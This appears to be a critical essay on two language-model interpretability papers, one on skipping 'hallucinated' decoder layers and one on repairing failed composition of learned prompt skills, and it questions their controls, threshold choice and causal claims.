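*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* uses a repair to support a claim about hallucination. To measure how sharply a layer reverses the previous one, it compares Δ₁ and Δ₂, the changes that the previous and current layers make to the next-word probabilities:

c = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| × |Δ₂|)

which is 1 when both layers push in the same direction and −1 when they push in opposite directions. When c falls below a threshold, the method labels the layer as hallucinated and partly skips it by mixing its output with the stream that entered it:

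new output = α × output + (1 − α) × input

The output is the input plus what the layer adds, so this formula multiplies the layer's addition by α. The paper sets α to 1/(1 + e^(−βc)), which is meant to skip more of a layer when its reversal is stronger. But at the best-performing setting, β = 0.01, α is always between 0.497 and 0.5, so the method roughly halves what every flagged layer adds, however strong the reversal.

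On LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.72 to 41.74 percent, or about 16 more correct answers out of 817. This was the best result from five thresholds tried on the same benchmark, so picking the best threshold probably inflated the gain. The average gain across the five was about 1 point. On other benchmarks, including school mathematics, the method raised scores by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Small gains on such varied tasks might reflect a general improvement in the model's output and have little to do with hallucination.

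The paper compares the method with four other ways of reducing hallucination and varies the layer at which skipping may begin. Starting at layer 4 instead of 16 cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 55 to 37 percent, so applying the method to early layers can do a lot of damage. The paper also reports a preliminary experiment that skipped deeper layers one at a time. Removing a layer with strong reversals tended to improve accuracy, except at the final layer. This is some evidence that the label identifies layers a model can do without.

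Given Wang and Veitch's results, the main experiment should also have halved the same number of randomly chosen or unflagged layers at similar depths. If that helped just as much, flagging layers would add nothing. Even if halving the flagged layers helped more, that wouldn't show that hallucinations originate in deep layers, because those layers might only amplify earlier errors.

### Skills that fail together

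*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from repairs. A skill here is a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input to a model whose weights stay fixed. One skill shifts digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits. The skills generally worked well alone, but when a model had to apply two in a single step, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent, compared with 88 to 100 percent in separate steps.

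To try to recover a lost first skill, the researchers copied part of the residual stream at one layer from a run in which that skill still worked. In three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 failing cases. In 18 of those 19, it also worked clearly better than copying from a run with the wrong skill. These gains don't establish that the first skill was lost at the layers where the copying helped.

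Several other results count against that reading. The researchers searched for the best layer, tokens and source run separately for each case. When they fixed one site per model and used a related measure of success, the site beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases and matched the individually chosen site in only 4. In 12 of the 19 successful repairs, the right answer could be worked out from the source run's answer, for instance by replacing each digit with its complement. In those cases, the copied activations may have supplied a nearly finished answer rather than the step that had failed.

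The paper also examined skills that edit a name or a total in a record, where models tended to lose the second skill. The researchers blocked the second skill's tokens from attending to the first skill. In the smaller of two models, blocking this attention at every layer increased the share of outputs with the second edit by 44.2 percentage points. Blocking it only in the first third of the layers increased the share by 39.4 points, compared with 7.2 for the middle third and 0.2 for the last. But the paper says such results show where the intervention works "without identifying where the unmodified model's loss originates".

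Results from the larger model support that caution. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the first skill at every layer, they restored 89.3 points. This is unsurprising, because it amounts to running the second skill alone in a slightly different position. Blocking attention in only the first third of the layers restored 43.7 points, and doing so in only one of the other thirds restored 4.3 or 0.5. These gains add up to just 48.5 points, so much of the repair required blocking attention in more than one third at once. The first third was by far the best one to block, but blocking it alone left about half of the loss in place.
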